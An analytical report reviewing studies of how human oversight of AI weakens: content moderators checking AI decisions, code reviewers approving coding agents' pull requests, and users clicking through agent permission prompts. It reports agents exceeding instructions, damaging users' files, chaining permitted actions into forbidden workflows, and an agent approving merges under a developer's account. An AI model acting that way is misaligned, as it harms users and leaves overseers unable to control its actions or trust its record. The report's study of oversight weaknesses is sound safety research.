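Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared decisions on ten uncivil comments from AOL's website. The comments came from five categories, including hate speech, violence and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The moderation company OpenWeb had already processed them with its AI system and paid moderators. OpenWeb then asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up.

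| Who decided | Share of decisions to publish | Agreement with AI | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 70% | – | 60% |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 60% | – |
| Users | 66% | 65% | 54% |

The AI and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments. That is little better than chance, since two reviewers who published 70% and 50% of comments at random would agree half the time. In three of the four disagreements, the professionals blocked a comment that the AI had let through, so they were evidently not approving everything it approved.

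Ten hand-picked comments are too few to estimate how often moderators agree with AI in general. The AI's decision was also provisional. It sent each comment it published to a moderator to check, so blocking one was part of the normal process. Barnoy also warns against treating the professionals' decisions as the correct standard, because they apply company policy and manage legal risk as well as judging incivility. The study covered a single decision on each comment, so it provides no evidence on whether agreement changes as moderators grow used to the system.

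### Repeated exposure to false claims

Moderators might also get worse because of the content they see. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this on employees of TaskUs, which moderates content for technology firms.

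In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

A second experiment with 239 other moderators tested a remedy. When they first saw the headlines, some moderators rated them for accuracy instead of interest. Repetition made false headlines more believable to those who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy. Surveys of the general public in India and the Philippines had produced similar results.

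The experiments tested exposure to content, and the moderators saw no AI flags or suggestions, so the results cannot show whether an accuracy prompt would stop someone from accepting a classifier's decisions without checking them. The experiments also covered only one session, in which each repeated headline appeared twice. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect could build up and make moderators less accurate over time, but they did not test this.

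In the first experiment, repetition increased belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. This looks more like a lower threshold for belief than a reduced ability to tell true from false. But at work, moderators may see false claims repeated more often than true ones, which would make the two harder to distinguish. Moderators who already judge whether each claim is true may have some protection that those who only delete highlighted words probably lack.

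### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain about moderation decisions. Under Article 20, platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule doesn't apply to the original decision, which software may make alone. Vargas Penagos describes human involvement under the Act as one of several procedural safeguards for users' rights.

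The article requires platforms to handle complaints diligently, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require staff to judge a post before seeing the software's decision. A platform could employ qualified people who nearly always confirm that decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether those people had examined the posts. Staff who handle complaints can also face the same pressure as other moderators. A former contractor for Meta told Bloomberg that appeals added to his work while his daily quota stayed the same.

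### Whether appeal reversals reveal a decline

X's transparency reports show that it had 1,486 moderators in the EU, half as many as in 2023, according to The Star. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 report as showing that the company automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech. People therefore handled nearly all the flagged posts, but these figures do not show how carefully they looked or how often they rejected a flag.

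The Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The reversal rate depends on the people who handle appeals as well as on the moderators, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that moderators are getting worse.

Suppose software flags 100,000 posts, 40,000 of them wrongly. Moderators accept all the correct flags and some of the wrong ones. Users appeal 10% of wrongful removals and 2% of correct ones, and appeal reviewers mistakenly restore 5% of the correctly removed posts they review.

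| Scenario | Wrong flags that moderators catch | Innocent posts removed | Appeals | Wrongful removals that reviewers correct on appeal | Decisions reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 700 | 35% |
| Moderators get worse | 50% | 20,000 | 3,200 | 80% | 1,660 | 52% |
| Moderators and appeal reviewers get worse | 50% | 20,000 | 3,200 | 53% | 1,120 | 35% |

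If only the moderators get worse, the reversal rate rises from 35% to 52%. If the appeal reviewers also get worse, the reversal rate can stay at 35% while the number of innocent posts removed more than doubles. Appeals still rise, but they could also rise because the platform grew, changed its rules or made appealing easier. A less accurate classifier would have a similar effect even if the moderators stayed as careful.

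Appeals reveal even less about harmful posts that moderators wrongly leave up. Someone who reported such a post can complain, but if only software flagged it, there may be nobody to challenge the decision. Outsiders could notice a sudden jump in reversals and ask what caused it, but they could not reliably detect a gradual decline in review quality.

### The records a long-term study would need

No published study appears to have tracked how often the same moderators agreed with AI over months. The Reddit logs come closest, because they identify moderators and cover years, but they do not record every case a moderator looked at.

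Such a study would require platforms to release a record of each decision, with a pseudonym for the moderator, the date and how long that moderator had used the tool. The record would also need to show what the tool suggested, which version was running, whether the moderator saw the suggestion and how long the post was open. Researchers would also need independent verdicts on a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Without those verdicts, they could measure changes in agreement but not in the catch rate. Researchers might be able to get these records through Article 40 of the Act, which lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks.

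Moderators review so many items that a decline would be easier to measure here than in most workplaces. If planted errors made up 2% of a moderator's 1,500 daily items, the moderator would see 90 of them in three working days. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes 80 in each period. But moderators in insecure jobs could reasonably fear that employers would use individual scores to dismiss them. Platforms could reduce that risk by giving the individual records only to outside researchers, who would publish results for groups.

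## Programmers reviewing code written by AI agents

Open-source programmers review code in public, whereas platforms keep most moderation decisions private. GitHub, where many of these programmers work, records who reviewed each pull request, when, and what they decided. Researchers have used these records to follow the same people for months as they reviewed code from AI agents. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

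A pull request shows the lines of code that its author wants to add, change or delete. Reviewers read those lines and can attach inline comments to them. They then submit a review in which they approve the change, ask the author to revise it first, or comment without deciding either way. The same person may review the code again after a revision, so one pull request can have several reviews from one reviewer.

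### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The most direct evidence that these reviewers become more lenient comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, published in June 2026. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and covers GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The researchers selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and who together submitted 11,429 reviews over 207 days, from January to July 2025. GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI Codex and Cursor wrote most of the code.

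The researchers split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. They also divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest, and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on. This second method shows a larger change because it compares the first tenth of reviews with the last.

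| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

These approval rates are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request and then approves it has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once before approving the same change has a rate of 50%. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, about nine of which correspond to a fall in comment-only reviews. Part of the rise could therefore be because reviewers needed fewer rounds of discussion, not because they accepted changes they would once have rejected. Requests for changes also tend to come in early rounds, so their decline could have the same cause.

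The researchers checked whether reviewers had become more lenient towards all code. They collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects, where 728 people had reviewed both kinds of code. In January, reviewers approved agent code in 30.7% of reviews and human code in 37.8%. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent code. General leniency would have raised both rates, so the drop for human code is fairly strong evidence against it.

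It is harder to rule out a change in the kind of work that agents did. The median size of their pull requests stayed flat, which the researchers take as evidence that the changes did not become easier to review, but size is a weak measure of difficulty. A one-line change to a login check can take more thought to review than several hundred lines of routine tests. If developers increasingly gave agents the routine work and kept the difficult work for themselves, approvals of agent code would rise and approvals of human code would fall, as they did here.

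Reviews also took longer to arrive, with the median time after a pull request was opened rising from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early halves to 13.5 hours in their late halves. Most of that time is presumably waiting, so the increase does not mean that people read more carefully. The researchers suggest that reviewers had built up a backlog or given routine agent work a lower priority. If reviewers had been approving changes to clear a backlog, delayed reviews should have been more likely to end in approval, but the researchers found almost no correlation between delay and approval.

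### Better code or less careful reading

The researchers favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because reviewers comment mainly when they find something to fix. If the code improved, they would approve more and comment less even if they read it as closely as before. A fall in comments could also mean that the agents needed less steering. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error.

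The agents were getting better. Their developers updated all four during 2025. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems reported on GitHub, rose from 1.96% in August 2024 to 78.4% in April 2026. Benchmark scores don't show how many faults were in the pull requests that these 400 people saw, and the study did not measure code quality, but at least some of that progress probably carried over to those pull requests.

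The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time. Approvals should rise with the date if better agents explain the increase, and with the number of reviews a person has done if habituation does. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers and found that experience predicted approval, while the date added little. But each reviewer's experience increases along with the date, and the median reviewer submitted only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate.

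Even if a study cleanly separated the effect of developers' experience from that of the calendar date, a rising approval rate could have an explanation other than worse review. Many developers review code that they asked an agent to write. With practice, they may learn to give clearer instructions and choose tasks that the agent can handle. The pull requests they review would then improve as they gained experience, and approving more of them would be correct.

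The results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points among people reviewing Copilot's code. The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were 3.8, 1.8 and −1.4 points, none clearly different from zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approvals of Copilot, Devin and Codex all rose by about nine points. This could equally mean that the reviewers changed or that all three agents improved. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison, which covers 75 reviewer-agent pairs, is too small to be conclusive.

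Only 52% of the 400 reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The individual figures are too noisy to infer from this that about half of reviewers resist habituation. Someone with 17 reviews has eight or nine in each half, and chance alone would often move their approval rate by 20 points. The study provides good evidence that the average rose, but it doesn't show which reviewers changed.

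Records of what happened after approval would help show whether reviewers were becoming careless or the code was improving. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used AIDev to count reverts, in which a project undoes a change it has already merged. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. Reverts miss faults that nobody notices. Still, if reviewers were becoming careless and the code was no better, the revert rate should be higher for changes they approved late in the period than for those they approved early. If the code had improved enough to justify the extra approvals, the rate should hold steady or fall.

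### Fewer comments, but no vaguer

Two of the original researchers returned to the same data three months later. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, expected that reviewers who had stopped reading closely would write less informative comments. They analysed 10,104 inline comments for variety of vocabulary, variety of words within each comment, technical detail (such as function names, file paths and line numbers) and whether the comment called for action.

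None of the four measures declined as reviewers gained experience, so reviewers were still explaining their objections as fully as before. The average comment was 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. The drop in words per review in the earlier study therefore came from fewer comments, not shorter ones.

This result is evidence against a general decline into vague, half-hearted feedback. It is less informative about rubber-stamping, because reviewers who approve a change without reading it usually leave no inline comments to analyse. The comments would look just as good if reviewers had read half the pull requests carefully and approved the rest without reading them.

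Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers' comments changed over time. They used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each person's later comments had moved from their earlier ones. The distance was larger than when they shuffled the same person's comments. But reviewers moved in different directions, so there was no common trend towards carelessness. Some of the movement may reflect a change of subject, since people review different parts of a program in March and in July.

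Other studies also do not show a general decline in effort. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the amount of discussion on agent pull requests and the time projects took to merge them both stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined review conversations in 300 projects. According to a summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But neither result follows individual reviewers, so newcomers who are still careful could hide a decline among experienced reviewers.

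### More agent changes get a review

Whether anyone reviews a change is a separate question from how closely they read it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full pull-request histories, up to February 2026, of 2,860 public projects that had received work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was roughly 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human code.

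Merging also slowed down. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Pull requests written by humans took longer throughout, and their median rose from about five hours to eight.

The two findings are compatible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the opposite of the habituation that the earlier study reported. Theirs concerns how many changes get a review, while the earlier one concerns what a given reviewer does during a review. The studies also barely overlap in time, since the habituation data end in July 2025, about when the share of unreviewed agent code began to fall steeply.

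Reviewers who catch a smaller share of the faults in each change can still stop more faults overall if they review more changes. Suppose people review half of all agent changes and catch 80% of the faults in them, so that they stop 40% of all faults. If they later review 88% of changes, their catch rate could drop to about 45% before they stopped fewer faults overall. This assumes that faults are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes.

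Projects seem to skip review for changes they consider safe. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of their refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, and 25% of their bug fixes. These rates varied much less for human code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and likewise found that people put more effort into an AI-written change when it had a limited scope, a clear rationale and someone who would take responsibility for it afterwards. If the newly reviewed changes were mostly low-risk, the extra reviews stopped fewer faults than the example suggests.

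About half of the pull requests written by agents received no review comments, compared with 38% of those written by humans. These figures cover the whole period, so they do not show that reviews became shallower over time.

Companies may also differ from open-source projects. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells analytics for software teams. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. If the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, not their share, it could partly reflect a larger volume of code. Even so, a company that has not checked its own records should not be reassured by the open-source trend towards more review.

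### Who counts as an independent reviewer

A review offers less protection if the only person who reads the code is the one who asked for it. For agent pull requests, the main results depend on whether that person counts as the author or as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues grouped pull requests by who took part in the discussion, then averaged each group's share across projects. In the table, the developer who set the agent to work counts as the pull request's author.

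| People involved in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent is considered a tool, the developer who used it is the author, and only 25% of agent pull requests received an independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is considered the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agent pull requests rises to about 66%. The same records therefore support both the claim that agents have roughly halved independent review and the claim that they have increased it by more than a third.

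The stricter count better indicates whether review will catch a serious mistake. A developer can spot bugs in code an agent wrote, so reviewing it is more useful than rereading their own code. But that developer also wrote the instructions, wants the change merged and may not notice that the request itself was mistaken. On the stricter count, independent review of agent code has grown only modestly. Unreviewed changes declined mostly because projects reviewed more of their changes, not because more people joined each review.

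The same ambiguity affects a study that classified pull requests by the account that opened them. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, looked for comments or reviews from anyone other than the author and AI bots. They found none on 79% of the merged pull requests that people had produced with AI, compared with 19.8% of those that people had produced alone. When an agent had opened the pull request through its own account, fewer than 2% of merged changes lacked outside human feedback, but the developer who had given the agent the task counted as an outsider. The same person's review of the same code could therefore be counted or not, depending on whose account submitted the code.

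Duma and colleagues report an even larger figure for unreviewed code, with no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Differences between projects account for much of this figure, so it is not clear evidence that people neglect agents' code. Among projects that had both agent and human pull requests in the sample, 29% of the agent ones and 35% of the human ones had no recorded review, and people took part in about 30% of each kind. The researchers also counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, so the unreviewed total would include any that were approved without comment, whether or not the approver had read the code.

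The amount of visible review also varies by agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests. In 79% of them, there was no visible exchange of feedback and no sign that a reviewer had edited the code. Feedback or reviewer edits were visible in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but in only one of Codex's 167. If developers switched agents, the overall review rate could rise or fall sharply without any reviewer changing their habits.

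### Comments per thousand lines in AI research projects

Faulty code in an AI research project can affect how developers train or test later models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They published the data to support a proposal to test whether developers understand the work AI does for them.

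The researchers looked for traces of AI use, such as a label that the tool adds to the code's history. They separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, and the table excludes them. The table's figures for length and comments per request are calculated from the published monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, traces of AI |
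|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People still reviewed most pull requests, but they left far fewer comments per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues attribute the decline to reduced attention, but much of it comes from pull requests getting longer. In code with no trace of AI, comments per thousand lines fell by 54%, while comments per pull request fell by 24%. Reviewers who spend about the same effort on each pull request will leave fewer comments per line when the pull requests are longer.

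Longer pull requests can still weaken review. If people give a 600-line change little more time than they once gave a 370-line one, they must read faster or skip parts. The cause would be workload rather than familiarity, so it could affect even a reviewer in their first week. The comments might also have declined because the code had fewer faults per line, or because AI review tools had already pointed out the obvious ones.

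Comments on code without traces of AI also fell to less than half their earlier rate. Some of that code was probably AI-written, since the detection method misses tools that leave no label. Growing used to AI is a poor explanation for any decline in comments on the human-written code.

The eight-point gap in review rates in the table disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few busy projects that review less of their AI code seem to account for the gap.

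The trend is more worrying among fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%. Part of the fall in review came from repositories that joined the sample during the period. In projects active throughout, the rate in June 2026 was still 44%. The researchers defined the group by its volume, not by its use of AI, but these accounts still show that human review is most likely to disappear because high-volume work is merged without a second person looking at it, rather than because individual reviewers gradually pay less attention.

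### Rotating reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotation policies that stop any one person from reviewing too large a share of agents' pull requests. The study did not test such policies, and there appear to be no published trials of them.

Rotation would help most if leniency grows with the number of agent changes a person has reviewed. If a team spreads 1,000 reviews over ten people instead of two, each person does 100 reviews instead of 500. Reviewers would then become lenient more slowly, but they would still become lenient unless time away from agent code reverses the effect, which nobody has measured.

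If approvals are rising because reviewers have too much work, rotating reviewers will help only if it moves work to people with more time. If approvals are rising because the code is better, or because reviewers have learned which oddities are harmless, rotation will replace well-calibrated reviewers with people who raise more false alarms.

Rotating reviewers also means that some changes go to people who know the code less well. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research that links reviewers' expertise to the quality of software after release. Someone new to a part of the program may be more suspicious of an agent's change but fail to see that it breaks something elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues quote practitioners who worry that shallow reviews already leave teams with a poor understanding of their own code. A team could limit the loss of expertise by rotating only among people who know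 that part of the program, though small projects may have only one such person.

### Auditing long runs of approvals

The same study recommends "streak audits", in which a second person inspects the work of a reviewer who has approved many changes in a row. It did not test these either. Their usefulness depends on how often a careful reviewer would also approve that many changes in a row.

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are faulty. A careful reviewer who stops 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones approves about 96% of all changes, and so has roughly a one-in-six chance of approving the next 50 in a row. A reviewer who approves everything unread always will. On a large team, many of the runs of approvals that trigger an audit will therefore come from careful reviewers, and they will produce more such runs as the agent improves.

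The audit can help to tell the two reviewers apart, but not reliably. If the auditor finds every fault, rereading 50 approved changes will turn up at least one fault 64% of the time for the careless reviewer and 19% of the time for the careful one. One audit, whether it finds no faults or a single fault, is therefore weak evidence of how well someone reviews. Several audits of the same person would give a clearer answer, but would require rereading hundreds of changes.

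Reviewers who know the rule could also avoid an audit by raising an occasional trivial objection, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel. Auditing a random sample of approvals would be harder to game and would also catch faults that a careless reviewer lets through between objections. A team could still use runs of approvals to decide whose approvals to sample more heavily.

Before auditing a reviewer, a team needs to know that a person did the reviewing. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a London startup where Manji was technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the product, excluding those by bots, had an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. The agent was sometimes passing on Manji's decision and sometimes making its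 own, but nobody recorded which. A streak audit there could have attributed the agent's decisions to Manji.

Software that detects changes in writing style is not yet a good way to tell whether reviewers are missing more faults. Yu and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a set of comments came from the earlier or later half of a person's reviews. It scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from zero to one, while guessing "later" every time scored 0.71. Even a perfect score would show only that a person's comments had changed, which could happen without the person missing more faults.

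A large company could test these remedies by randomly assigning some teams to rotate reviewers, others to have random audits and the rest to continue as before, then comparing what share of planted errors each group catches. If it compared only approval rates, rotation could appear to work because people new to an agent reject more of its good code.

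## Users approving the actions of coding agents

With a permission prompt, a user approves or rejects a single step before the agent takes it, whereas a programmer reviewing a pull request judges code the agent has already written. There is good evidence that people approve many of these prompts without reading them, and some evidence that they do so more as a session goes on. The evidence on whether this changes over months is weaker.

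### A command on one line

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can also choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes.

In most commercial agents, the approval prompt shows the raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such systems, ranks this among the least informative ways to present a request. Agents show more for file edits, because they can display the old and new text side by side.

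An approval prompt may not tell the user what a command will do. For example, it may give the name of a script but not what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap between the two groups. Even a clear prompt covers only one step, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to something the user has forbidden.

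Developers decide whether to approve an agent's action dozens or hundreds of times a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Reviewing 100 prompts for 15 seconds each would take 25 minutes.

### Security warnings over three weeks

Browsers, phones and antivirus programs interrupted people with warnings long before coding agents did. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 earlier studies of how people get used to such warnings. In one, people clicked through a rapid series of dialog boxes, and only 14% immediately noticed when the message changed. None of the 11 studies followed people for longer than one session.

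Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments. In the first, 15 people viewed security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. On average, they looked at 9.1 places on each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Visual areas of the brain also responded less to repeated warnings. Their attention only partly recovered overnight.

The second experiment measured behavior over three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had checked that the students knew all four. About 37% of the warnings included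 a dangerous permission.

Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warning changed each time, with new colours, symbols or animations, the rate fell from 87% to 76%. Varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, so they may have learned to treat the warnings as false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it would have affected both groups. That is a good reason to attribute the 21-point gap between the groups to habituation, but it doesn't explain the 11-point decline among students who saw varied warnings. Impatience could have contributed too, because students had to find another app each time they rejected one.

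This study is the best evidence that people get worse at answering permission requests over several weeks, because the researchers knew which requests were dangerous and followed the same people throughout. The students each saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. A developer using a coding agent could see that many in one morning, so habituation might set in much sooner, although developers may care more about their own files than the students did about an assigned task.

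Varying the design of prompts is less promising for coding agents than these results suggest. A new colour may make users look at a prompt, but it won't help them understand the command. The students also couldn't switch the warnings off, whereas developers can often switch off prompts that irritate them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported a much larger test in August 2026. It paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

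The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The overall figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance is not a serious concern. But the figure doesn't explain why people missed the command. A tester could catch about 14% by reading one prompt in seven and recognising every danger among those, or by reading every prompt but rarely understanding the commands. Anthropic does not report how long testers looked at the prompt or how many safe commands they rejected, either of which would help distinguish these explanations.

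The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Someone paid to complete a coding session has little reason to spend time on a prompt that cannot hurt them. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. The catch rate among developers working on their own projects may well be higher than 13.6%, but we can't estimate how much higher from this experiment.

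The decline within sessions is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who saw it early and different testers who saw it late. Only testers who got through 50 prompts could see the command after that point, and they may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the command, or how many testers saw it late.

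This kind of selection would have to be severe to explain the whole drop. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands, hasty ones catch 3%, and neither kind changes during a session. The rate would fall from 17% to 5% only if careful testers made up 64% of those who saw the command early and 9% of those who saw it late. So individual testers probably did get worse at catching dangerous commands during the session. They may have become habituated, or they may have learned from 50 harmless prompts that danger was rare, as baggage screeners may do. Either change would have occurred within one session, like the vigilance decrement, so it can't be used to predict how the same testers would perform after six months.

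Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. It had a commercial interest in the change, and it reports that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests. That interest is a reason to want an outside replication, and the method is simple enough for another organisation to repeat.

An independent experiment from the same month found a much higher catch rate under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

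| Experiment | Requests that people should have rejected | Share they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, same design every time | 37% of requests | 87% at first, 55% after three weeks |
| Vance and colleagues, varied design | 37% of requests | 87% at first, 76% after three weeks |
| Anthropic | One per session | About 17% early in a session, 5% after 50 prompts |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 requests | 59.6% |

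Yan's participants met unwanted requests often, read them in plain language and had only 18 to answer. Any of these conditions could have helped them. Some participants may also have been happy for the assistant to exceed its instructions, which would make the figure a poor measure of attention. They allowed 88% of the requests to phone the airport and confirm a flight, but only 21% of the requests to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

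Cutting the number of prompts did not help in Yan's experiment. For a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and left participants with ten prompts, seven of them for unwanted actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions. Even the full eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so cutting prompts might still help someone who faces hundreds.

### Single actions and whole plans

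Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine some requests more closely than others.

Users would approve plans and single commands at different rates even if they read both with equal care. A safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and the user may reject it to ask for changes. Most single commands are routine steps that the user has no reason to refuse. The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% approval rate.

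In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Five months later, they approved 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or newer users may behave differently. Anthropic may also have counted the prompts differently.

Plans are still better suited to human review than individual actions. A plan is in ordinary language, arrives once per task and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. The user can also change a plan before the agent has done any work.

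Approval prompts are worth reading when the action could do serious damage. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a careful reader catches 80% of the dangerous ones, and 15 seconds of a developer's time costs 33 cents. Reading every prompt is worth the cost only if the average dangerous action would do more than about $4,100 of damage. If all the dangerous actions are among the 5% of prompts that involve deleting files or sending data elsewhere, reading only those prompts is worth the cost once the average damage exceeds about $210. Users would therefore have more reason to read each prompt if the agent asked only about such actions.

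Many users say they check some permission requests more carefully than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to delete, write or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

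A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". These reports are direct evidence that people change as they grow used to an agent, but they depend on people noticing and admitting their own carelessness. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. Relaxing can also be sensible. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, which limits the harm it can do.

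Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and give a stronger warning when they cannot. They also caution software makers against treating repeated approvals as a user's settled preference. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports that caution, since 13 of its 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. When a different design let them approve actions within a set boundary, such as one folder, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some people grant broad permissions to avoid more clicking.

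### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Users can stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that experienced users were more likely to turn them off. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

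Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

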